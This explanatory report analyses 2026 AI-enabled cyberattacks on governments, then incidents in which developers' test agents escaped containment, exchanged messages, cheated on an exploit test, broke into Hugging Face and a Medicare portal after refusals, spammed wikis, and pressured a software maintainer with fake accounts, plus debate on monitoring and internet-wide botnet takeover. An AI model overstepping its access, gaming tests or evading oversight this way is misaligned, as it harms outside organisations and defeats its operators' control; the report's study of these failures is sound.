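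### Canada's export-permit system

Canada's foreign ministry learned on 25 November of a breach in the online system exporters use to apply for permits, including permits for military goods. It restored the system on 28 November. At first the government did not say whether the attackers had taken anything. On 1 December the foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the breach had affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people and organisations, according to The Canadian Press' *Export data breach affected 4,600 people, organizations and 125,000 documents* (2026).

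Canada's claim about AI is less direct than the headlines about an AI-enabled breach. In Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister of Foreign Affairs on cyber security breach* (2026), Anand said that officials had found the breach after detecting unauthorised activity on government networks that "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools. Her claim about AI was about this wider activity, which had gone on for several weeks. She seems to mean that the permit breach was part of it, but she did not say so outright.

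Officials have not explained what evidence points to AI, named the attackers or described the kinds of data involved (Computer Crime Research Center, *Canada Says 125,000 Documents Affected in Breach of Export Permit System*, 2026). They have also not linked the activity to the European or British attacks, though they said other organisations in Canada and abroad had seen similar incidents.

Of the three government cases, Canada's has the best-documented harm, because the ministry counted the documents and the people affected. It is less clear whether the harm depended on AI. In its *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer* (2026), the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said that many of the underlying techniques and vulnerabilities were well known and that AI helped attackers to find and use them faster. If so, a patient human attacker might also have got into the permit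 system, but later, and perhaps only if no one had fixed the vulnerability by then.

### Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attack on the night of 26 November and took many of its online services down as a precaution. Two days later it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and called it an attempt to gain unauthorised access. Payments continued. Universal Credit, which 8.4 million people were receiving in August, was back online by 2 December, and the state pension platform followed about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*.

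The department's own decision to disconnect caused the disruption that the public noticed. In ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio said this was the right decision, because an organisation has no other safe option when it cannot tell how far an attacker has got. The department says it has no evidence that customers' data was lost, though some of the affected systems held personal data and the investigation continues.

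Ministers described AI's role with varying confidence. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" that AI had enabled the attack. Later in the same answer, he said "we are confirming that it was an AI ...". Downing Street said that day only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI had enabled it, as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Pat McFadden, the minister in charge of the department, said it believed AI tools had been involved.

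The weaker wording fits the published evidence better, because speed and "nature" are the only grounds anyone in government has given. The government has not said which agency made the assessment, which tool the attackers used, or whether agents ran the attack or helped a person run it. It has also not named a suspect.

### What speed and pattern can prove

Speed is good evidence that software carried out an attack, but ordinary attack software is fast too. Microsoft describes a more specific pattern for ARTEX, with bursts of varied requests, rapid retries, and jumps from one stage of an attack to the next at machine speed. It would be hard to write a program with fixed instructions that adapts in this way.

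How much the pattern proves depends on how often attackers produce it without AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of serious attacks now use AI agents, that 90% of those show the pattern, and that 30% of the others show it as well. The probability that an attack with the pattern used AI is then

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

If only 5% of the other attacks show the pattern, the probability rises to about 95%. If AI agents carry out one attack in ten instead of half, and 30% of the others still show the pattern, the probability falls to 25%. Nobody has published values for these quantities, so an attribution that uses Burnham's first formulation could be nearly certain or only a guess.

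Direct evidence would remove most of the doubt. In the South Korean case, according to Censys, an ARTEX installation linked to the campaign was exposed on the internet for months and probably also held records of attacks on other companies. No government has described comparable evidence from its own case.

An attacked organisation also has a reason to prefer the AI explanation, because a new kind of attack is less embarrassing than an old weakness that nobody fixed. The NCSC's findings suggest that the same incident often involves both. But a government may withhold strong evidence so that attackers don't learn what investigators can see. Until the results of the investigations are published, outsiders can't tell whether a government is withholding evidence or guessing.

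### What the national totals show

If AI is causing many more successful attacks, national totals should eventually rise. The NCSC's latest annual figures predate the wave, so they are useful mainly as a baseline.

| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Cases that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, cases needing support fell by 21% and nationally significant cases fell by 61%. The categories match from year to year, but each depends on a different decision. Victims decide whether to report, and NCSC staff decide which cases to support and how serious they are. The fall from 204 to 80 could mean far fewer serious attacks, or that the agency graded or selected cases differently. Either way, the baseline is too unstable for fifty extra serious attacks caused by AI to stand out. TechRider.ro's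 *Atacurile cibernetice asupra Marii Britanii se intensifică pe fondul dezvoltării AI* (2025) gives a figure of about 90 for 2024, so the count more than doubled in one year and more than halved in the next.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Next year's totals may well confirm such a rise but not its cause. Organisations that keep hearing about AI-enabled attacks may look harder for intrusions and report more of them, and new legal duties to report would also increase reporting.

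On 27 October the head of Norway's National Security Authority, Arne Christian Haugstøyl, said that successful cyber operations against Norwegian businesses had tripled over the past six months, as Evans (2026) reports in *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack*. Successful operations are a better measure than attempts, but Haugstøyl gave no underlying numbers, so the increase could be from five to fifteen. The six months also began about three months before ARTEX was available, so the tool cannot explain all of the rise.

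Other widely used measures were already getting worse before attackers had capable agents. In its 2025 breach report, the telecoms company Verizon found ransomware in 44% of the breaches it studied, up from 32% a year earlier. Verizon's data year ends in October and its report comes out the following spring, so the 2026 report came too early to measure the wave that began in September. Google's Mandiant estimated that the average time between a patch's release and attackers' first use of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. That earlier fall makes it harder to attribute a shorter gap in 2026 to AI.

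The patch-to-exploit gap also misses much of what ARTEX's users do, because many of the attacks linked to the tool relied on weak or already known passwords, which have no patch date. Most ransomware counts come from websites where gangs name victims who have refused to pay, so they leave out victims who pay quietly and may include false claims. They would also miss a theft with no ransom demand, and the Commission says it knows of no demand in its case.

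### Records that would isolate AI's effect

Investigators would first have to record what they know about AI use in every incident and how they know it. A recovered console or model account would count as confirmation, and a pattern in the logs as a probable sign. Investigators would also need to distinguish incidents where they looked for AI use and found no sign from those where they did not look. Suppose AI plays a part in 40% of incidents every year and investigators always detect it when they check. If they check 10% of incidents in the first year and 50% in the second, the reported share rises from 4% to 20% even though the true share has not changed.

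Even perfect records of AI use would not show which attacks would have happened anyway. That requires a comparison group. One approach would compare organisations with neglected systems open to the internet, which the FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding, with otherwise similar organisations that have few such systems. Suppose that annual breaches in the exposed group rise from 20 to 35 per 1,000 organisations after September 2026, and in the other group from 10 to 14. The estimated effect of the wave is

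(35 − 20) − (14 − 10) = 11 breaches per 1,000

A before-and-after comparison of the exposed group alone would have given 15. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. It would overstate AI's effect if a hostile state had started to target the exposed organisations for an unrelated reason, and understate it if AI also caused some of the extra breaches in the other group.

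Definitions have to stay fixed throughout. In a small study, the confusion over whether ConnectWise's attackers accessed 2,250 customer accounts or merely tried to sign in to them would hide the effect. Decoy systems such as Amazon's help because their owner can keep them the same from month to month and nobody has to decide whether to report an attack. They measure attempts well but reveal little about losses, since they contain nothing valuable.

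The study would also have to be large. If 1% of organisations suffer a serious breach in a normal year and AI raises that to 1.5%, researchers would need about 7,700 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Only a large insurer, a national agency or a company with as many customers as Microsoft is likely to have records on that many organisations.

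## AI agents that broke into real systems during testing

The governments attacked in late 2026 had to infer AI's role from the speed and pattern of the activity. AI's role is not in doubt in another group of incidents that year, in which AI developers, and in one case AISI, were training or testing agents that acted on outsiders' systems. No criminal directed the agents, and the developers held records of what they did.

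### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had entered part of its network. Hugging Face had contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's report *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

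According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been testing several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test that it later used on GPT-6 Astra. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages, got online and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

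ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages, so the incident arose largely from tasks that may have had no solution. The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they continued because they wrongly assumed that the grading program would also check how they had found it.

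The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and internal credentials. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found that nobody had tampered with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Other agents entered a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

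Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days of the agents' first access to its servers on 11 July. OpenAI took longer, although it had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchanging messages, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. The staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant these observations were, so they repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Agents were back online by 8 July, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

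OpenAI then quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

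### The wiki and the notices to other organisations

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered another episode before OpenAI disclosed it. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled those it had already shared. Fortune (2026) reported activity elsewhere, including nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built.

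By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and the Hugging Face intrusion was still the most serious it had found, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). The notices covered unauthorised activity in general, not only break-ins, and posting thousands of messages on a wiki is far less serious than taking credentials from a company's servers.

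### The Australian Medicare portal

One of the notices went to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When the Medicare statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent broke in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

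Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents the government tabled in parliament. The table compares these delays with those in the Hugging Face case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | by 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | by 21 July | 10 September |
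| Longest possible time from access to notice | 10 days | 83 days |

For at least 29 of the 83 days, OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach but had not told Services Australia. It then emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Services Australia had not detected the breach itself, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

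The first official account of the wider activity was too reassuring. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the agents' use of three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the three belonged to Victoria's health department. OpenAI later said agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, along with aggregate survey statistics. It also admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The minister responsible for Services Australia asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site.

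### Cases at Meta, Anthropic and AISI

Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a security evaluation. The company blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026). Meta has published much less than OpenAI, so its explanation is harder to check.

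In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

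During an AISI test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. AISI says nobody was harmed. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked.

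One possible explanation was that the model treated everything in the test as make-believe. But it attacked just as often when AISI told it that the target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model may also treat the claim that the target is real as part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often but more often stated that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may behave better when a test is obvious.

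### What these incidents add to the evidence

The targets were real organisations. Unlike AISI's Zero Energy range, Hugging Face had defenders, who detected the agents and shut them out, but only after the agents had taken credentials and private data. One case is not enough to estimate a success rate against live defenders, but it shows that agents can do real damage before defenders stop them.

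The incidents also add a source of attempts that the expected-loss formula would miss if it counted only criminals and spies. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was trying to answer an ordinary research question, and nobody at OpenAI wanted the portal's files.

Developers' logs are also more complete than a victim's and include the text of the model's reasoning. A developer can therefore say with confidence that an agent acted, and often why. It also knows how many runs went normally, which threat reports don't show. OpenAI says its review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If it examined two billion runs and notified 100 organisations, it notified one for every 20 million runs. That ratio is not the risk per run, because the review continues and a single intrusion can involve many agents, but a developer could calculate the risk from the same records.

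The incidents are weaker evidence about the products the public uses, because the agents in the Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI cases lacked some or all of the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Suppose one run in 1,000 would otherwise lead to an intrusion. A hundredfold cut would reduce the intrusions in a million runs from 1,000 to ten. That is a great improvement, but the rate would still be too high for a company that runs billions, since each billion runs would produce 10,000 intrusions.

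OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system may reflect lessons from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the system would catch a different one.

The companies also chose what to disclose, so the best-documented cases may not be typical. California's lawsuit states that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated the models' behaviour independently, but OpenAI gave them data on only one week of the activity, according to a New York Times report cited in a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator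 Blumenthal (2026).

### Rogue agents or failed containment

Albanese's office called the Medicare agent "a rogue AI agent", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI prefers "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The word "rogue" focuses attention on the agent and can make the company that ran it look uninvolved.

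People who treat the events as a warning about autonomous systems point out that no human ordered the attacks. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". In its account, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might help the group. One agent described an action as unauthorised in its reasoning, but went ahead after another agent approved it without the authority to do so. Other agents refused to take part. This is more than a single program pursuing a badly written instruction, although the agents' overall aim was still to pass the test.

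Others see an ordinary containment failure that was the operator's responsibility. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test* reports that Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular said OpenAI should have physically separated the test environment from the public internet. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* called the wider story an economic and geopolitical contest "dressed up as a Terminator story". OpenAI's own findings support much of this reading. The company reduced its models' safeguards, did not use its reasoning monitors on these tests, and restarted the tests after missing the significance of earlier warnings.

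The disagreement is over whether better containment would be enough. OpenAI's repair in July failed immediately, which suggests that patching one weakness at a time will not contain capable agents. Physical separation, which OpenAI had not tried, might well have protected Hugging Face, but it could not have protected the Medicare portal because the agent needed the web to do its research. For tasks like that, the operator has to control what an agent does online, either by training it to stop when a site refuses access or by monitoring it closely enough to intervene.

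OpenAI chose the agents' tasks, safeguards and level of monitoring, so calling the agents autonomous does not excuse the company, regardless of who is legally liable. "Rogue" is a fair description of agents that exceeded their instructions, but it does not adequately explain how they were able to reach other people's systems.

### Investigations and lawsuits

American states have acted first. In August a coalition of them demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that led to the Hugging Face hack until it could show that it was in control. On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced that he was investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection laws. He called the incident an "AI lab leak" (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026). Delaware's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI a year after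 approving its for-profit restructuring (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California filed a civil suit alleging that OpenAI knowingly tested risky models in an unsafe environment, ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety measures. The state also alleges that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI says it has since tightened isolation, network access and monitoring.

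US Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry into the breach and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office raised the possibility of a federal crime. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

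Australia's federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator with power to enforce significant penalties, and a possible offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Legislation is due in 2027. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged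 that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell the victims.

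## How demonstrations change the perception of risk

The laboratory accidents led to investigations of particular companies. Officials had been warning about AI-enabled attacks in general since April, often soon after a test result or a developer's announcement. These results and announcements showed what AI systems could do, and officials had to judge what that implied about future attacks.

### Official warnings from April to December

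In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, called such models "warning shots" and told organisations to treat their defences with ten times the urgency. But he did not yet see AI as a national security threat. He said the models were "not finding new attacks" but "just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Clarke, *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*).

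The British financial authorities went further on 15 May. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, said in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, and did so faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. The statement did not name a model. The best public evidence at the time, from Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview and from AISI's tests, only partly supported the claim. Mythos Preview had found flaws that people had missed for decades, but it was less reliable at carrying out a whole attack. Even the newer version often failed to finish The Last Ones, which AISI thinks a human expert could complete.

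CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the statement, argues that the concern "is not hypothetical" because Verizon's latest report found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a vulnerability. That was the first time in 19 years that this route had overtaken stolen passwords. But Verizon's data end in October 2025, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the trend predates that announcement.

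Other officials relied openly on the developer. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, uses the words "Anthropic says" to introduce the model's ability to find and exploit zero-days. The attribution is careful, but it means the agency's warning adds little evidence of its own.

Some figures from the tests also changed meaning when they were cited elsewhere. In July, *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, put the cost of a full attack with Mythos Preview at $5,000–$10,000. It added that cheaper models such as DeepSeek could cost as little as $50–$100 per attack. These are the costs of using about 100 million tokens, AISI's limit for one attempt at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview at first succeeded in three of ten attempts, which puts the cost of a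 success at roughly $17,000–$33,000. The DeepSeek model that AISI tested did worse on that range than a Claude model that had never finished it, so a $50 attempt would probably fail.

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It predicts that the most advanced models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and adds: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

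The agencies cited no model, test or incident, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they did not refer to secret sources either. They may have had some, but readers could judge the statement only by its signatories' reputations. The forecast was right in one respect, since a model solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had expected, but it was also hard to get wrong because the agencies didn't specify what would happen, to whom, or within how many months.

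By August the NCSC could cite real incidents, in which the developers' test agents had acted on outsiders' systems. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in an NCSC statement that relying on detecting such behaviour afterwards "will not be enough" and called for real-time oversight.

The NCSC's annual review of 3 November was calmer. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* quotes its statement that AI "did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them". According to techUK's summary, the NCSC expects states to be able to use AI in their cyber operations by 2028. If the summary is accurate, the forecast was already out of date when it was published, because Anthropic had described a Chinese state campaign using Claude a year earlier.

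After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of the leading models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation. Engadget reports that the agency advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated. *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber, reports the advice as "probably" outdated.

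This was the best supported of the three main warnings, because it followed a published test with stated limits. In remarks quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh repeated the most important limits, saying the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about who can use the model today, but it matters less to an organisation planning for 2027, when Haigh expects open-weight models to have caught up.

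The cut-off date is only a rule of thumb. No model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026, so an assessment written in February 2026 rests on the same assumptions as one written in 2025. One written in July would not have considered ARTEX. An old assessment can still be partly right. The NCSC's own 2025 forecast, which predates the cut-off, was that AI tools would very likely give more attackers the ability to break into systems, and the spread of ARTEX has borne that out.

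The descriptions of the threat grew more alarming, but the recommended measures hardly changed. The financial authorities said they were introducing no new expectations, the Five Eyes agencies said their recommended actions "are not new", and Haigh said much the same of his. All three told organisations to patch faster, deal with obsolete systems and restrict access. The clearest change was in speed. Haigh asked organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours instead of days.

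On 5 December a British spy chief warned of "broad, complex cyber disruption ahead" and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, according to the Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI’s ‘Catastrophic Risks’ and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

### What surveys and share prices can measure

Official statements show what institutions were willing to say in public. Measuring whether a demonstration changed anyone's mind is harder.

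In 2025 Andy Ward of the security company Absolute Security said his firm's research had found that 54% of chief information security officers felt "unprepared to respond to AI-enabled threats", as quoted in Data Centre & Network News' *AI set to supercharge cyber threats by 2027*. He gave neither the wording of the question nor the size of the sample, and his company sells security products. The answer is also ambiguous. A security chief could say "unprepared" because the company's systems are poor, even if the threat seems modest, or because devastating attacks seem likely, even if the systems are excellent. The survey came before Mythos Preview, so it can serve at best as a baseline for a later one that asks the same question.

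Investors offer a sharper measurement, because they reveal their opinions by buying and selling. Aldasoro and colleagues studied the shares of security companies around 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They first estimated how each share normally moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, using data from December to 20 March, before news of the model first leaked. They then calculated

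abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the index

If a share normally moves 1.2 times as much as the index, and the index falls by 1%, the predicted return is −1.2%. If the share falls by 5% that day, its abnormal return is −3.8%. The security companies' abnormal returns, added up over the days after the announcement, fell sharply, including those of CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had been given access to the model.

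So the announcement probably did change investors' views. If they had concluded only that attacks would get worse, security companies' shares might have been expected to rise, since customers would need more protection. Instead the shares fell, and Aldasoro and colleagues report that most observers thought investors expected AI to make existing security products obsolete. They also offer a more optimistic explanation, that companies will use the new models to defend themselves and buy less from outside. The study can't separate these explanations, and neither is about how much damage attackers will do. It covers only about a week and adjusts only for the Nasdaq, so other news about the security industry could account for part of the fall.

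An experiment could isolate the effect on opinions about risk. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred security chiefs to read AISI's Zero Energy result or a similarly long account of an ordinary breach, and ask them to estimate the probability of a serious attack on their organisation within a year. A third group could read the result along with AISI's caveats. Asking again three months later would show whether the effect lasted, and comparing the groups' budgets would show whether it changed spending.

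### The warning of an internet-wide botnet

The year's most disputed warning came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an essay on 12 September arguing that the AI industry should slow down. According to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026), he worried that in six to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under one controller), and put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

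Amodei was extrapolating from the Hugging Face intrusion. METR, one of the two organisations that investigated it, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours that the industry needed to "pace the frontier".

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, called Amodei's botnet claim "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the agents would exploit so many machines, how the botnet would survive on the internet, or how it would escape the police. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, objected more broadly to the argument that because AI can hack everything, it can control everything and will therefore kill everyone. He thought the incidents were worth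 taking seriously, but complained that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when they should have been strengthening their systems.

Others made technical objections. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said there was "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". He was answering a former Anthropic employee who had said that models could spread to thousands of computers. The objection applies less to Amodei's botnet scenario, since hijacked computers could run ordinary malware while the model stayed in a data centre.

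In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points to that dependence as a weakness. A company that runs a commercial model can cut the attackers off, and attackers who use an open-weight model must pay for computing. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The constraint is real, but attackers can loosen it by running agents on stolen keys, as Amazon's decoy systems recorded. Those thefts were still far smaller than a swarm would need to hold the whole internet.

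Amodei wrote that the Hugging Face incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, but that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused catastrophic damage, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. In an earlier essay, he had worried that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. If laws take a year or more to write, a government that waits for such damage before drafting them will not have them in place when it happens.

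This is a good argument against demanding a catastrophe as proof, but it doesn't include the mechanism Martin asked for. False alarms also come before any harm, so the timing of a warning can't show whether it is a good one. Amodei's forecast is also hard to check. He said a swarm "could be capable" of a takeover within a period that ends in September 2027, so he won't be refuted if no takeover occurs by then. He also didn't say what share of the internet's computers the swarm would have to control, or for how long.

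A narrower version of the warning is better supported. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to cause many billions of dollars in damage. The damage could spread because customers install updates from those providers automatically. There is some evidence that agents would try this. According to Franzen, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public store of Ruby software components, in May. Sabin's article also describes researchers at the company Calif who used AI to help build a worm, a program that spreads by itself, which could take over WeChat accounts without the owner clicking on anything. People directed that work, and neither case shows that agents could spread through many networks while defenders responded.

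Commercial interests complicate the dispute but don't settle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports that some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype to generate excitement, and a model that seems dangerous can also impress buyers. But Amodei was asking for limits on his own industry, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. The security companies that disagreed with him also have products to sell.

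### How far a demonstration should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much weight a demonstration deserves. Take the claim that AI will materially raise losses from cyberattacks next year. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that an official thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and then learns that an AI system has taken over a test network. If the claim is true, there was a 90% chance of seeing such a demonstration. The belief afterwards is

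(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × chance of the demonstration if the claim is false)

| Chance of the demonstration if the claim is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 10% | 69% | 3% |

The same demonstration shifts the official's belief by seven points in the first row and by 49 in the second. The whole difference comes from how often the demonstration would have happened anyway.

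For any real test, that second probability depends on the claim. Zero Energy is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a small, hardened network from a favourable starting point, because a model without that ability would be very unlikely to succeed 12 times out of 12. For the claim about losses, the same result is closer to the first row. Losses might stay flat because defenders patch faster, safeguards hold, or criminals already make enough money from leaked passwords, and the model would have beaten the range in each of these cases.

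PromptLock, the university ransomware prototype, is even weaker evidence. Researchers can build such a prototype whether or not any criminal would find it useful, so its existence should barely change estimates of next year's losses. Finding the same program on a victim's computer would be much stronger evidence.

A demonstration also reveals little about a new model if older models could have done the same. According to CyberScoop, an Amazon report persuaded the US government to put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, although older Claude models and open-weight Chinese ones could already do what the report described.

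The opposite mistake is to dismiss a result because the score rose only modestly. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cyber benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and calls this "solid incremental progress". But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, and the difference between the two models was much clearer in Anthropic's Firefox experiment.

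Selection can make a good demonstration nearly worthless. Suppose that a company runs 20 independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a striking result if the claim about losses is false, and announces only the most striking. The chance of having something to announce is then

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

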